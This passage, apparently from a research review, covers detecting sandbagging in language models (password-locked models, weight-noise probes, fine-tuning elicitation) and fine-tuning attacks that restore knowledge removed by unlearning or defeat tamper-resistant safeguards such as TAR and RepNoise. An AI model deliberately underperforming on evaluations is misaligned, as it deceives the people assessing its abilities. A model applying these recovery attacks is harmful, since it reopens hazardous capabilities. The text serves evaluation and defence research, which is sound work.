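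Refusals soon fell to almost zero, but no model improved on the tests, and most scores dropped. During the game, the blue team also tried mixing in the models' own earlier transcripts, but stopped when the honest Llama 8B improved by 9%. After the game, the researchers tried much lower learning rates and mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the models' other abilities, but the results were no better.

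Cedar and Oak attempted the questions and got them wrong rather than refusing, so there was no reason for training on harmful requests to improve their scores. Anti-refusal training did work on a circuit-broken model in *The Elicitation Game*. According to the researchers in the exercise, earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests, which makes an improvement more likely but can also raise the scores of models that aren't sandbagging. Training on their own data caused no false alarms, but it didn't reveal any sandbagging either.

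### Adding noise to the weights

All of this training needs someone to write good answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method without training, in which an evaluator adds small random numbers to a model's weights and measures how its score changes. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying skill. The evaluator still needs the correct answers to mark the test, but doesn't have to train the model on them.

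Tice and colleagues drew the noise from a bell curve centred on zero and added it to every weight. They raised its standard deviation σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the whole sequence with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

ξ = highest score with any amount of noise / score without noise

A model that scores 30% without noise and 45% in its best attempt with noise has a ratio of 1.5. Because the second score is the highest of about 500 attempts, even a model that isn't sandbagging can have a ratio slightly above 1 by chance.

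They tested five small models (up to about 14 billion parameters) on shortened versions of MMLU, WMDP and a school science test. With a normal prompt, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.07. When a prompt told the models to do badly, the ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29 and were significantly higher than with the normal prompt in all 15 combinations of model and test. A simple classifier trained on these ratios correctly identified sandbagging in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

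A high ratio can be misleading when the original score is very low. The model with the ratio of 10.29 must have started below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing would have multiplied its score by more than 2.5. The ratio shows that something was wrong with the original answers, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

Tice and colleagues tested only one password-locked model. Its ratio of 2.737 on WMDP was encouraging but came from a single measurement. Their results table lists the same ratio for the 70-billion-parameter model on the science test, so one of the two may be a copying error.

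After the auditing game, the researchers tested the idea on Cedar and Oak. They attached untrained LoRA adapters filled with random numbers and scaled by σ, so the effective weight was W + σBA. They don't report the adapters' rank. A model can't learn anything from an untrained adapter, which removes one of the main objections to probing with adapters.

The researchers first checked that this low-rank noise worked on models prompted to sandbag, where it typically doubled scores. The effect was much smaller on the password-locked models, whose average ratio was 1.094 on tests where they were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied too much for an evaluator to rely on them for any one model. Cedar reached 1.25 on general reasoning and science, but noise also raised its scores after the researchers had supplied the password,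 when it was no longer sandbagging.

Ratios were higher the further a model scored below the original Llama 70B (a correlation of 0.74), both with and without the password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concludes that noise can reveal underperformance but not whether it is deliberate. This undercuts Tice and colleagues' claim that the gains are distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. They had expected the effect to be weaker on harder tests, where noise may destroy the skill as easily as the sandbagging. The method also takes a lot of compute on long tasks, because the model has to repeat them at many noise levels.

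### When good answers are scarce

Training a reasoning model on Claude's demonstrations could disrupt its own way of working through problems, and open-ended research questions may have no correct answer to copy. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative when someone can at least judge the results, but it can't reward a skill the model never shows.

Another option is to train the model on answers from a weaker but trusted model. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tests this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on written answers. The researchers prompt the model to do badly only on olympiad mathematics. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model they treat as trustworthy, writes the training answers, only for subjects where gpt-oss-20b is already trying. The aim is to recover gpt-oss-20b's real performance on the olympiad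 problems.

This combines two difficulties. Oak showed that training on tasks where a model is already trying may have no effect on the task where it isn't. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained on a weaker model's answers often stopped well short of their full skill. The result could also look better than it should, because gpt-oss-20b sandbags only when its prompt tells it to. Training might make it follow its prompt less closely, which alone would raise its mathematics score. A model that had learned to sandbag without a prompt might not respond the same way.

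One verified answer to the right kind of question may therefore be more useful than any number of answers on other subjects. A single capture-the-flag demonstration raised Oak's score by 36 points, while the reasoning demonstration did not raise it. An evaluator with limited expert time would benefit from getting one good answer for each kind of dangerous task before collecting a second for any.

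## Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

The red team in the sandbagging exercise knew that Cedar and Oak still had their skills. Developers who use unlearning, by contrast, hope to remove hazardous knowledge completely. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly recovered this knowledge with a small amount of fine-tuning.

### How RMU works

Many of these studies test RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which the creators of WMDP published together with the test in 2024. RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Pick one layer. Let h(x) be its activation on a text x in the model being trained, and h₀(x) the activation on the same text in a frozen copy of the original. RMU draws a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimise

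loss = ‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where c sets how far to push and α how strongly to protect everything else. (This α is unrelated to the one that scales a LoRA adapter.) The first term drives the activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text says. The second holds the activation on harmless text where it was.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two hazardous questions produced (3, 1) and (1, 4). If cu is (0, 10), the first term is 9 + 81 = 90 for one question and 1 + 36 = 37 for the other. Once training has brought both values to zero, the later layers receive (0, 10) for both questions. Nothing in that input distinguishes the questions, so the model has to guess.

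RMU's loss does not refer to the facts themselves, and RMU typically trains only a few layers. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) changed only layers 5, 6 and 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers in some of their experiments. The other 29 layers kept their original weights, along with any knowledge those weights held.

The choice of direction hardly affects the WMDP score, which is another reason to suspect suppression. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a method closely related to RMU that adds cu to the original activation instead of replacing it. With a random direction, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% on WMDP and from 58.4% to 55.9% on MMLU. A direction associated with truthfulness lowered the WMDP score to 28.2%, and one running from negative to positive sentiment lowered it to 26.5%.

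These directions have almost nothing in common with a random one. Dang and colleagues prove that a random unit vector in d dimensions has an overlap of at most ε with any given concept direction, with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

provided ε is not too small. For d = 4096, the width of Zephyr-7B, and ε = 0.05, that is about 98.8%. Three nearly unrelated pushes therefore had much the same effect on hazardous questions. They also had side effects that depended on the direction: the truthfulness push raised the model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. Dang and colleagues compare the random push to flooding the model's internal signal with noise, which obscures the knowledge. Taking away a random direction, instead of adding one, left WMDP at 50.2%.

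This makes suppression likely. A more direct test is to try to get the knowledge back.

### Three studies from 2024

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models with LoRA. Ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects were enough to bring back most of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed. Ten such examples can't have taught a model biology or computer security, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues also recovered most of it without training, by removing particular directions from the model's activations. This would be expected to work if RMU adds noise along a direction, and the method resembles the abliteration of refusals.

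Deeb and Roger measured how much of the forgotten material an attacker can recover if they already know part of it. They found that fine-tuning on the training facts described earlier recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on the separate test facts.

The 88% figure overstates how much of the lost accuracy returned, because it includes questions a model would get right by guessing. If a hypothetical model scored 60% originally and 25% after unlearning, recovering 88% of its original accuracy would mean reaching 52.8%. It would have regained 27.8 of the 35 lost points, or 79%.

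*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* studied benign relearning, in which an attacker recovers unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning the model on only harmless, public text. After fine-tuning on medical articles, an unlearned model again produced harmful information about biological weapons. Another model reproduced passages word for word after fine-tuning on general facts about the Harry Potter books. The results can't be summarized as a single percentage of knowledge recovered, because much of the evidence consists of written answers and copied text.

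Of the three studies, the one by Łucki and colleagues is the most informative about adapters. The other two present their findings as results about fine-tuning in general, and neither was designed to determine what rank an adapter would need.

Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts to be removed through fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Researchers often add facts through fine-tuning to test unlearning, because they then know exactly what the model should forget. A method that passes these tests may do much worse on real hazardous knowledge.

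*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from 2026, gives a possible reason. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which measures how much that weight matters for them. It then compares this list of sensitivities, F, before and after unlearning:

change = ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖

The researchers applied NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted text, to Llama-3.1-8B. When the target was a book the model had learned through extra fine-tuning, the sensitivities changed by 13.29% on the book and by 0.03% on related text that the model was meant to keep. When the target was the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, they changed by 6.06% on the hazardous text and by 12.24% on harmless text from the same fields. Knowledge added by fine-tuning seems to sit in a small region that unlearning can change separately, while knowledge from pre-training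 seems to share its weights with related knowledge. The researchers caution that the book's related text may also have been less closely tied to its target inside the model, which would make the 0.03% figure less impressive.

### What a rank-16 adapter recovered

The same paper provides some of the clearest evidence on adapters. The researchers ran one fixed relearning attack on models unlearned with 11 methods. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes at a low learning rate. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% on hazardous biology and 65.7% on general knowledge.

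| Unlearning method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack | General, before attack | General, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 |

(Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO and DPO are related to NPO.)

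RMU and Adaptive-RMU looked best before the attack, since they had brought the biology score close to guessing with little loss of general knowledge. They also regained the most points, but they had lost more to begin with, and the share regained is almost the same for all of the first five methods. RMU lost 36.9 points in biology and regained 36.5, or 99%. The other four regained between 97% and 100%. DPO had removed very little knowledge and all of it came back, so its smaller gain of 5.7 points doesn't mean it is six times as robust as RMU.

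The 50 documents cover the same subjects as the test, so training on them could have taught the models some of the answers. But the same training had little effect on models treated with three other unlearning methods, which had barely changed the original model. Their average scores on biology and computer security moved by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, so models that still had the knowledge learned next to nothing from the documents. A model that never had the knowledge would be a better control, since it might have had more to gain. The recovered scores also stopped almost exactly at the original model's level, which is more typical of restoring suppressed knowledge than of learning a subject.

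Harmless knowledge came back as well. RMU had lowered accuracy on ordinary virology and college biology questions from 77.5% to 60.0%, and on ordinary computer security questions from 75% to 50%. Training the adapter on hazardous text returned both scores to their original values. The scores move in steps of 2.5 and 5 points, which implies only about 40 and 20 questions, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, RMU seems to have suppressed related harmless knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge, and the adapter restored both.

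The experiment gave the attacker an advantage because the unlearning, like the attack, used rank-16 adapters on the same matrices. If unlearning adds sB₁A₁ to a matrix, where s is the scaling constant, then an adapter with the same A₁ and with −B₁ in place of B₁ cancels it exactly, though the attack won't necessarily find that adapter. When unlearning changes all the weights of a matrix, a rank-16 adapter may be unable to undo the change exactly, but the knowledge can become usable again without an exact reversal.

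However, the attack was deliberately weak. The researchers used a learning rate at the low end of the range common in such work and tried only one setting. Since LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, a model that resisted this attack might not resist a better-tuned adapter.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also tests whether the change in sensitivities can predict how much knowledge an attack will recover, which would let evaluators skip the attack. Across the eight methods that hadn't badly damaged the model, the two correlated at 0.76. That figure depends on three methods that did almost nothing, so sensitivities changed little and there was nothing to recover. Among the other five, larger changes went with less recovery. DPO produced the largest change on hazardous text, 7.60%, and the smallest recovery. With so few methods, neither pattern means much,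 and the attack remains the better test.

### When recovery is really repair

Gradient ascent is a simple unlearning method that raises the model's loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep making the model worse at predicting the text long after it can no longer answer questions. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by a factor of around 10¹¹² on some of the hazardous material, and the model's general knowledge also collapsed.

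This is the damaged model mentioned earlier, which gained 16.5 points on the forget set and also improved in general knowledge. The table shows how much of each loss the attack recovered. The first row averages the biology and computer security tests.

| | Original | After unlearning | After attack | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | 54.6% | 24.5% | 41.0% | 55% |
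| General knowledge | 60.4% | 26.3% | 54.5% | 83% |

General knowledge, which nobody had tried to remove and which the attack didn't train, regained 83% of its loss, a larger share than hazardous knowledge regained. At the same rate of recovery, the hazardous score would have reached about 49% instead of 41%. The adapter seems to have repaired something the whole model needs, such as the ability to read a question and choose an answer letter, and this helped hazardous knowledge too, though less.

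On the same model, Zephyr-7B, RMU had lowered the general knowledge score by only 8.5 points. The attack then raised the hazardous knowledge score by 27.8 points, reversing 99% of the drop RMU had caused. Repairing the general damage could explain some of that gain but hardly all of it.

A few dozen documents about hazardous subjects can't have taught the gradient-ascent model law and physics, so its general knowledge must have survived the collapse, and at least some of the hazardous knowledge very likely remained in the weights too. But the 16.5 points are poor evidence of how well gradient ascent targets hazardous knowledge or how deeply it hides it, because the method had broken the model, and an attacker would have had little reason to use it until somebody repaired it.

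A broken model can also make unlearning look robust. Gradient difference, a variant that also trains on the retain set, left Zephyr-7B scoring 25.6% on general knowledge and about 24.5% on the forget set, almost the same as gradient ascent. The same attack recovered only 0.3 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack recovered nothing after gradient ascent. In these cases the adapter failed to repair the model, so the evaluator learns very little about what the model still knows. A longer attack might succeed, as the attack did, by chance or circumstance, in the one case where the repair worked.

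Near-zero recovery can also mean that unlearning never happened. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, RMU left the biology score at 83.0%, slightly above the original 81.5%. The attack changed the average by 0.1 points, which could be mistaken for resistance if seen without the biology scores.

### The inhibitor hypothesis

Qian and colleagues suggest that training on some facts, or on none of them, brings back all the rest because unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that detects a certain kind of context and suppresses the model's answers in it. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, fine-tuning on any part of the set has to disable it, which restores all the suppressed knowledge. The idea is similar to the "wrapper" that earlier work found around capabilities after fine-tuning.

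They tested this by trying to build a model with several inhibitors. Their method, layered unlearning, splits the forget set into parts and runs an existing unlearning method several times. With three parts, A, B and C, and a retain set R, the stages are:

1. forget A, while keeping B, C and R;
2. forget A and B, while keeping C and R;
3. forget A, B and C, while keeping R.

In the first stage, the model still has to answer questions about B and C, so it has to develop an inhibitor that applies only to A. The second stage should add an inhibitor covering A and B, and the third stage should add one covering all three parts. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model on B, this disables the second and third inhibitors, since both suppress B, and C comes back. The first inhibitor never affected B, so the fine-tuning creates no pressure to remove it, and A stays suppressed. Fine-tuning on A instead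 disables all three inhibitors and recovers everything. The hypothesis therefore predicts that recovery spreads from parts suppressed earlier to parts suppressed later, but not in the other direction.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem. They trained a simple classifier to recognise clusters of points on a plane, divided into groups A, B and R, and then made it unlearn A and B. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only from 1% to 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning gave no protection in the other direction. Retraining on A raised accuracy on B to 93% after ordinary unlearning and 96% after layered unlearning.

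In a second toy problem, the barrier worked in both directions. A language model with 4,288 weights had to predict sequences made of three symbols. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on either forgotten symbol raised accuracy on the other by about 43 percentage points. After layered unlearning, the gain was 17 to 20 points, whichever symbol came first. Qian and colleagues explain that the last stage may produce an inhibitor for B alone instead of one shared by A and B. That is possible, but the hypothesis then fits a barrier in one direction or in both, which makes it harder to refute.

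The tiny model also let them look for the inhibitor inside the network. They copied parts of the layered model into the ordinary unlearned one, then retrained it on A. Without any copied parts, accuracy on B rose to 78%. With the layered model's attention weights, it rose to only 55%, close to the 53% of the complete layered model. Copying the weights that encode and decode the symbols gave no protection. In this model, at least, the resistance is located in the attention weights, but nobody has yet shown the same in a full-sized language model.

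### Layered unlearning on WMDP

For the main experiments, Qian and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and divided 735 WMDP questions at random into three parts. They fine-tuned the model on one part, using either the multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material, and tested it on the others. They describe the method only as fine-tuning and give no rank. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would be extremely low for LoRA, so they probably trained the model's own weights, and the results are evidence about fine-tuning in general. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out questions.

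| Relearned | Tested | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

With ordinary RMU, fine-tuning on any third of the questions restored accuracy on the others to between 39% and 46%, as one would expect from a single inhibitor. With layered RMU, the order mattered, in the predicted direction. Fine-tuning on C left accuracy on A at 26%, no better than guessing, while fine-tuning on A raised accuracy on C to 50%.

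Each part has about 245 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and some of the smaller differences could be chance. The 17-point gap between 43% and 26% is far too large to be chance. Qian and colleagues also kept the best score from any pass through the data, which slightly favours the attack in every column.

Training on ordinary text weakened the barrier considerably. After relearning C from text, the score on A reached 36% with layered RMU, 11 points above guessing (25%), and 50% with ordinary RMU, 23 points above its score after unlearning (27%). The layered model recovered about half as much as the ordinary one, compared with only 6% as much after training on multiple-choice questions.

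An evaluator who attacked the layered model only with test questions would have greatly overestimated its protection. The gap was much smaller for ordinary RMU, so the weakness of the question-based attack became obvious only once a model resisted it. Relearning from text isn't always more effective, though. For unlearned dates of historical events, relearning B from questions brought A back to 40% in the layered model, compared with 33% from text. Models unlearned with SimNPO responded about equally to both.

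Layering also helped SimNPO, but the protection was more similar in both directions. Relearning B from questions raised accuracy on A to 54% with ordinary SimNPO and 42% with the layered version, while relearning A raised accuracy on B to 47% and 41%. All of these models kept most of their general knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 58% on MMLU before unlearning and 55 to 57% after the WMDP runs.

These experiments support the claim that ordinary unlearning acts on the forget set as a whole, and that training in stages can prevent this. They are weaker evidence that the model contains separate inhibitors, because a simpler explanation fits the same results. After the first stage, the model had lost A but still knew B and C. Fine-tuning the finished model on C may just move it back towards that earlier state, in which A was missing. The model was never in a state where it knew A but not C, so fine-tuning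 on A can't return it to one. If this explanation is right, the results would depend on the path training took through weight space and wouldn't require a distinct mechanism for each stage.

Either way, the knowledge in A may still be in the model. Relearning both B and C from text brought A back to 47% in the layered model, compared with 54% with ordinary RMU. The method also leaves C, the last part of the forget set, exposed. If anything, C was slightly easier to recover than before. A developer could put the most dangerous material first, but an attacker who had any of that material could use it to recover the rest.

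More parts would mean more barriers, but would also make training and testing harder. The model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, which is 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten. A thorough test has to try every combination of parts an attacker might hold, which is 6 combinations for three parts and 1,022 for ten. Qian and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings at every stage. They didn't test fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forgotten material, the attack that Łucki and colleagues had found sufficient against RMU.

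## Adapters and full fine-tuning on models built to resist tampering

Layered unlearning made some of the removed knowledge harder to recover but left the rest exposed. Other researchers have aimed for safeguards that survive any fine-tuning, a property they call tamper resistance. Tamper resistance matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or take them back. A tester can attack such a safeguard with an adapter or with full fine-tuning, and needs to know whether both would lead to the same conclusion.

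An adapter may be too weak to reopen a capability that full fine-tuning could reopen. Suppose a safeguard changed a weight matrix by an amount Δ, and let σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ be the strengths of that change along its principal directions, from largest to smallest. The largest share of Δ, by squared size, that a rank-r adapter can cancel is

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

If the weight change Δ is equally strong in 4,096 directions, a rank-16 adapter can cancel 16/4,096 of it, or about 0.4%. That may still be enough to restore the knowledge, which can return without an exact reversal of Δ.

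Conversely, a safeguard that holds against full fine-tuning may fail against an adapter, because the adapter takes a different path through the possible weights. This happened with a safeguard called TAR, though the difference didn't last. There is much less evidence that low rank alone makes an attack fail.

### The same models under both attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran both kinds of attack on the same 65 models. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions from each method. The other was a public TAR model. All 65 were meant to have lost hazardous knowledge of biology. The table lists the fine-tuning attacks.

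| Attack | Rank | Training text | Examples | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | Hazardous biology | 400 | 0.00002 | 25 |
| Full | – | Hazardous biology | 64 | 0.00002 | 16 |
| Full | – | Harmless biology | 64 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| Full | – | Harmless biology | 64 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| LoRA | 16 | Hazardous biology | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA | 16 | Harmless biology | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |
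| LoRA | 16 | Hazardous biology | 64 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| LoRA | 16 | Harmless biology | 64 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| LoRA | 16 | Wikipedia articles | 400 | 0.00005 | 50 |

Che and colleagues write that 16 fine-tuning steps are enough to reverse the best unlearning methods, although some of the runs they list took 25 or 50. A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 harmless biology texts raised the WMDP biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text can't have taught a model that much about hazardous biology.

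The next table shows WMDP biology accuracy for each method's best model version. The original model scored 70%. The score after the attack comes from whichever tampering attack worked best, so it can't be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

| Unlearning method | Weights it trained | After unlearning | After best attack | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Model's own | 26% | 57% | 70% |
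| RMU with latent adversarial training | Model's own | 32% | 64% | 84% |
| PB&J | Model's own | 31% | 64% | 85% |
| RepNoise | Model's own | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| TAR | Model's own | 28% | 36% | 19% |
| Circuit breaking | Rank-16 adapter | 26% | 66% | 91% |
| Gradient difference | Rank-256 adapter | 25% | 67% | 93% |
| ELM | Rank-64 adapter | 24% | 71% | 102% |

The three methods that used adapters lost more than 90% of their effect, and the five that changed the model's own weights lost less. That fits the idea that low-rank changes are easier to undo, but the methods differ in many other ways. The attacks also included full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit.

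LoRA and full fine-tuning had different levels of success across the tests. When Che and colleagues grouped attacks by how similar their results were, LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than prompt-based attacks resembled attacks on the model's internal activations. The better of the two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 models, fine-tuning did at least as well as a private prompt-based attack from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who ran only one kind of fine-tuning would lose some of that coverage.

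The experiment can't show whether rank caused the differences, because the adapters all had the same rank and the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

TAR looks far more robust than the rest, but these TAR models scored only 1.2 out of 10 on a test of chat quality, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore give little weight to their resistance. Longer attacks were also much more effective.

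### How TAR and RepNoise fared in a re-test

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper that introduced it, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), describes it as the first method to withstand its authors' red-teaming, which included 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of those attacks on the released model and added two of their own. Every run in the table used a learning rate of 0.00002 for 1,000 steps. The listed settings don't include the adapter's rank.

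| Attack | Batch size | Warm-up | Training text | Original result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32 | None | Hazardous biology | No recovery | Above 60% in best of five runs |
| Full | 64 | None | Hazardous biology | About 45% | Above 60% in best of five runs |
| Full | 64 | 30 steps | Hazardous biology | No recovery | Above 60% in best of five runs |
| LoRA | 64 | None | Hazardous biology | Most accuracy recovered | Most accuracy recovered |
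| Full | 64 | 100 steps | Hazardous biology | – | Most accuracy recovered |
| Full | 64 | 100 steps | Harmless biology | – | Most accuracy recovered |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the type of fine-tuning. In the original tests, full fine-tuning recovered part of the knowledge and LoRA recovered most of it. An evaluator who tried only full fine-tuning would have overestimated TAR's resistance to tampering, and the original paper did not emphasise the LoRA result in its security claims. LoRA's greater recovery is more surprising because it usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and here both used the same one.

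The low learning rate may have helped. Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of the TAR model began with very large gradients, and the loss rose sharply within the first few steps. They suspect this caused large weight changes that damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A 100-step warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, largely prevented the problem when followed by a gradual decay. An adapter initially has no effect on the model, and its effect grows slowly, especially at a low learning rate, so it may have had a similar benefit. This explanation fits the results but is a guess.

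The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also shrank when Qi and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds. In each of the three original settings, at least one full fine-tuning run scored above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. Two of those settings had originally shown no recovery, so changing the seed could move the result by about 35 points. Switching to a widely used Hugging Face training program made the attacks even more reliable.

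Averaging also made TAR look stronger in the original paper. The main table reported the average over all 28 attacks, and for biology 20 of them were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. If 27 attacks left a model at 25% and one raised it to 70%, the average would be 26.6%. The defence would look successful, but an attacker would use the one attack that works.

Qi and colleagues recovered some knowledge without any training. An earlier TAR model scored near 25% in the standard test format, but above 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become overcautious about harmless biology.

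Their tests of RepNoise gave similar results. RepNoise tries to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful requests by pushing its activations on them towards random noise. In the original tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The original code never shuffled the training data, so the attack gave the same result every time. At two of the three learning rates, repeating the attack five times with shuffled data was enough to make the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also brought back most of the harmful behaviour. These runs don't compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so they are evidence only about fine-tuning in general.

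### Searching for the strongest attack

One run can mislead, so an evaluator needs to search over settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TamperBench* for 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters, five of them with extra defences. Their nine attacks included LoRA and full fine-tuning as separate attacks, each using either harmful or harmless data. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

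They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They required the model to keep at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search sometimes selected models that complied with everything but were too damaged to be much help.

Every model scored above 0.74 after its most effective attack, including the five with extra defences. The strongest attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded as jailbreaks. Each score is the maximum over all nine attacks, so it doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning was stronger. The benchmark also tests refusals, not the removal of knowledge. Its main lesson for adapter probes is that a safeguard has to survive a search over settings before anyone can call it durable.

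Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same problem across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best of them last only a few hundred steps.

### Language models that never read the hazardous text

All of these safeguards try to change a model that has already learned the material. A developer can instead remove the material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

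Their filter first searched every document for a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. The strong version discarded any document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. The weak version used the same rule in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

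O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on two passes through a large collection of papers on hazardous biology, a total of 305 million tokens. With batches of 16 texts of 2,048 tokens each, this took about 9,300 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, the strongest earlier defence they tested.

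They ran two attacks with LoRA and two with full fine-tuning, but their main results report only the average and spread across all four. They mention only one learning rate, 0.00002, which is low for an adapter, and don't give the adapters' rank. If the adapters learned more slowly, including them in the average would make the filtered models look more resistant. For example, if the full fine-tuning runs reached 45% and the LoRA runs 31%, the average would be 38%, though a determined attacker could get 45%. The filtered models may resist both kinds of attack, but the combined figures can't establish that.

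Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles with the same settings did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This is expected if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering keeps a model from acquiring it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to make sure that a higher score meant more knowledge. Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives a score of 46%, far above chance. Fine-tuning could raise a model's score just by teaching it such a trick. They therefore used 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

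A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. When given a relevant passage from a scientific paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the passage.

### Protein models and the price of recovery

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the *Deep Ignorance* results to mean that up to 305 million tokens of training would recover what filtering had removed from the language model. That is a lot compared with what it takes to undo other safeguards, but only 0.06% of the tokens used to train the model originally. They put the price of one such full fine-tuning attack at about $50. Their estimate makes an earlier claim by Stephen Casper look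 too strong. He said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. Such models help researchers design proteins but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

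Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Filtering lowered the correlation between predicted effects of mutations on a viral protein and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.068 for the 650-million-parameter model.

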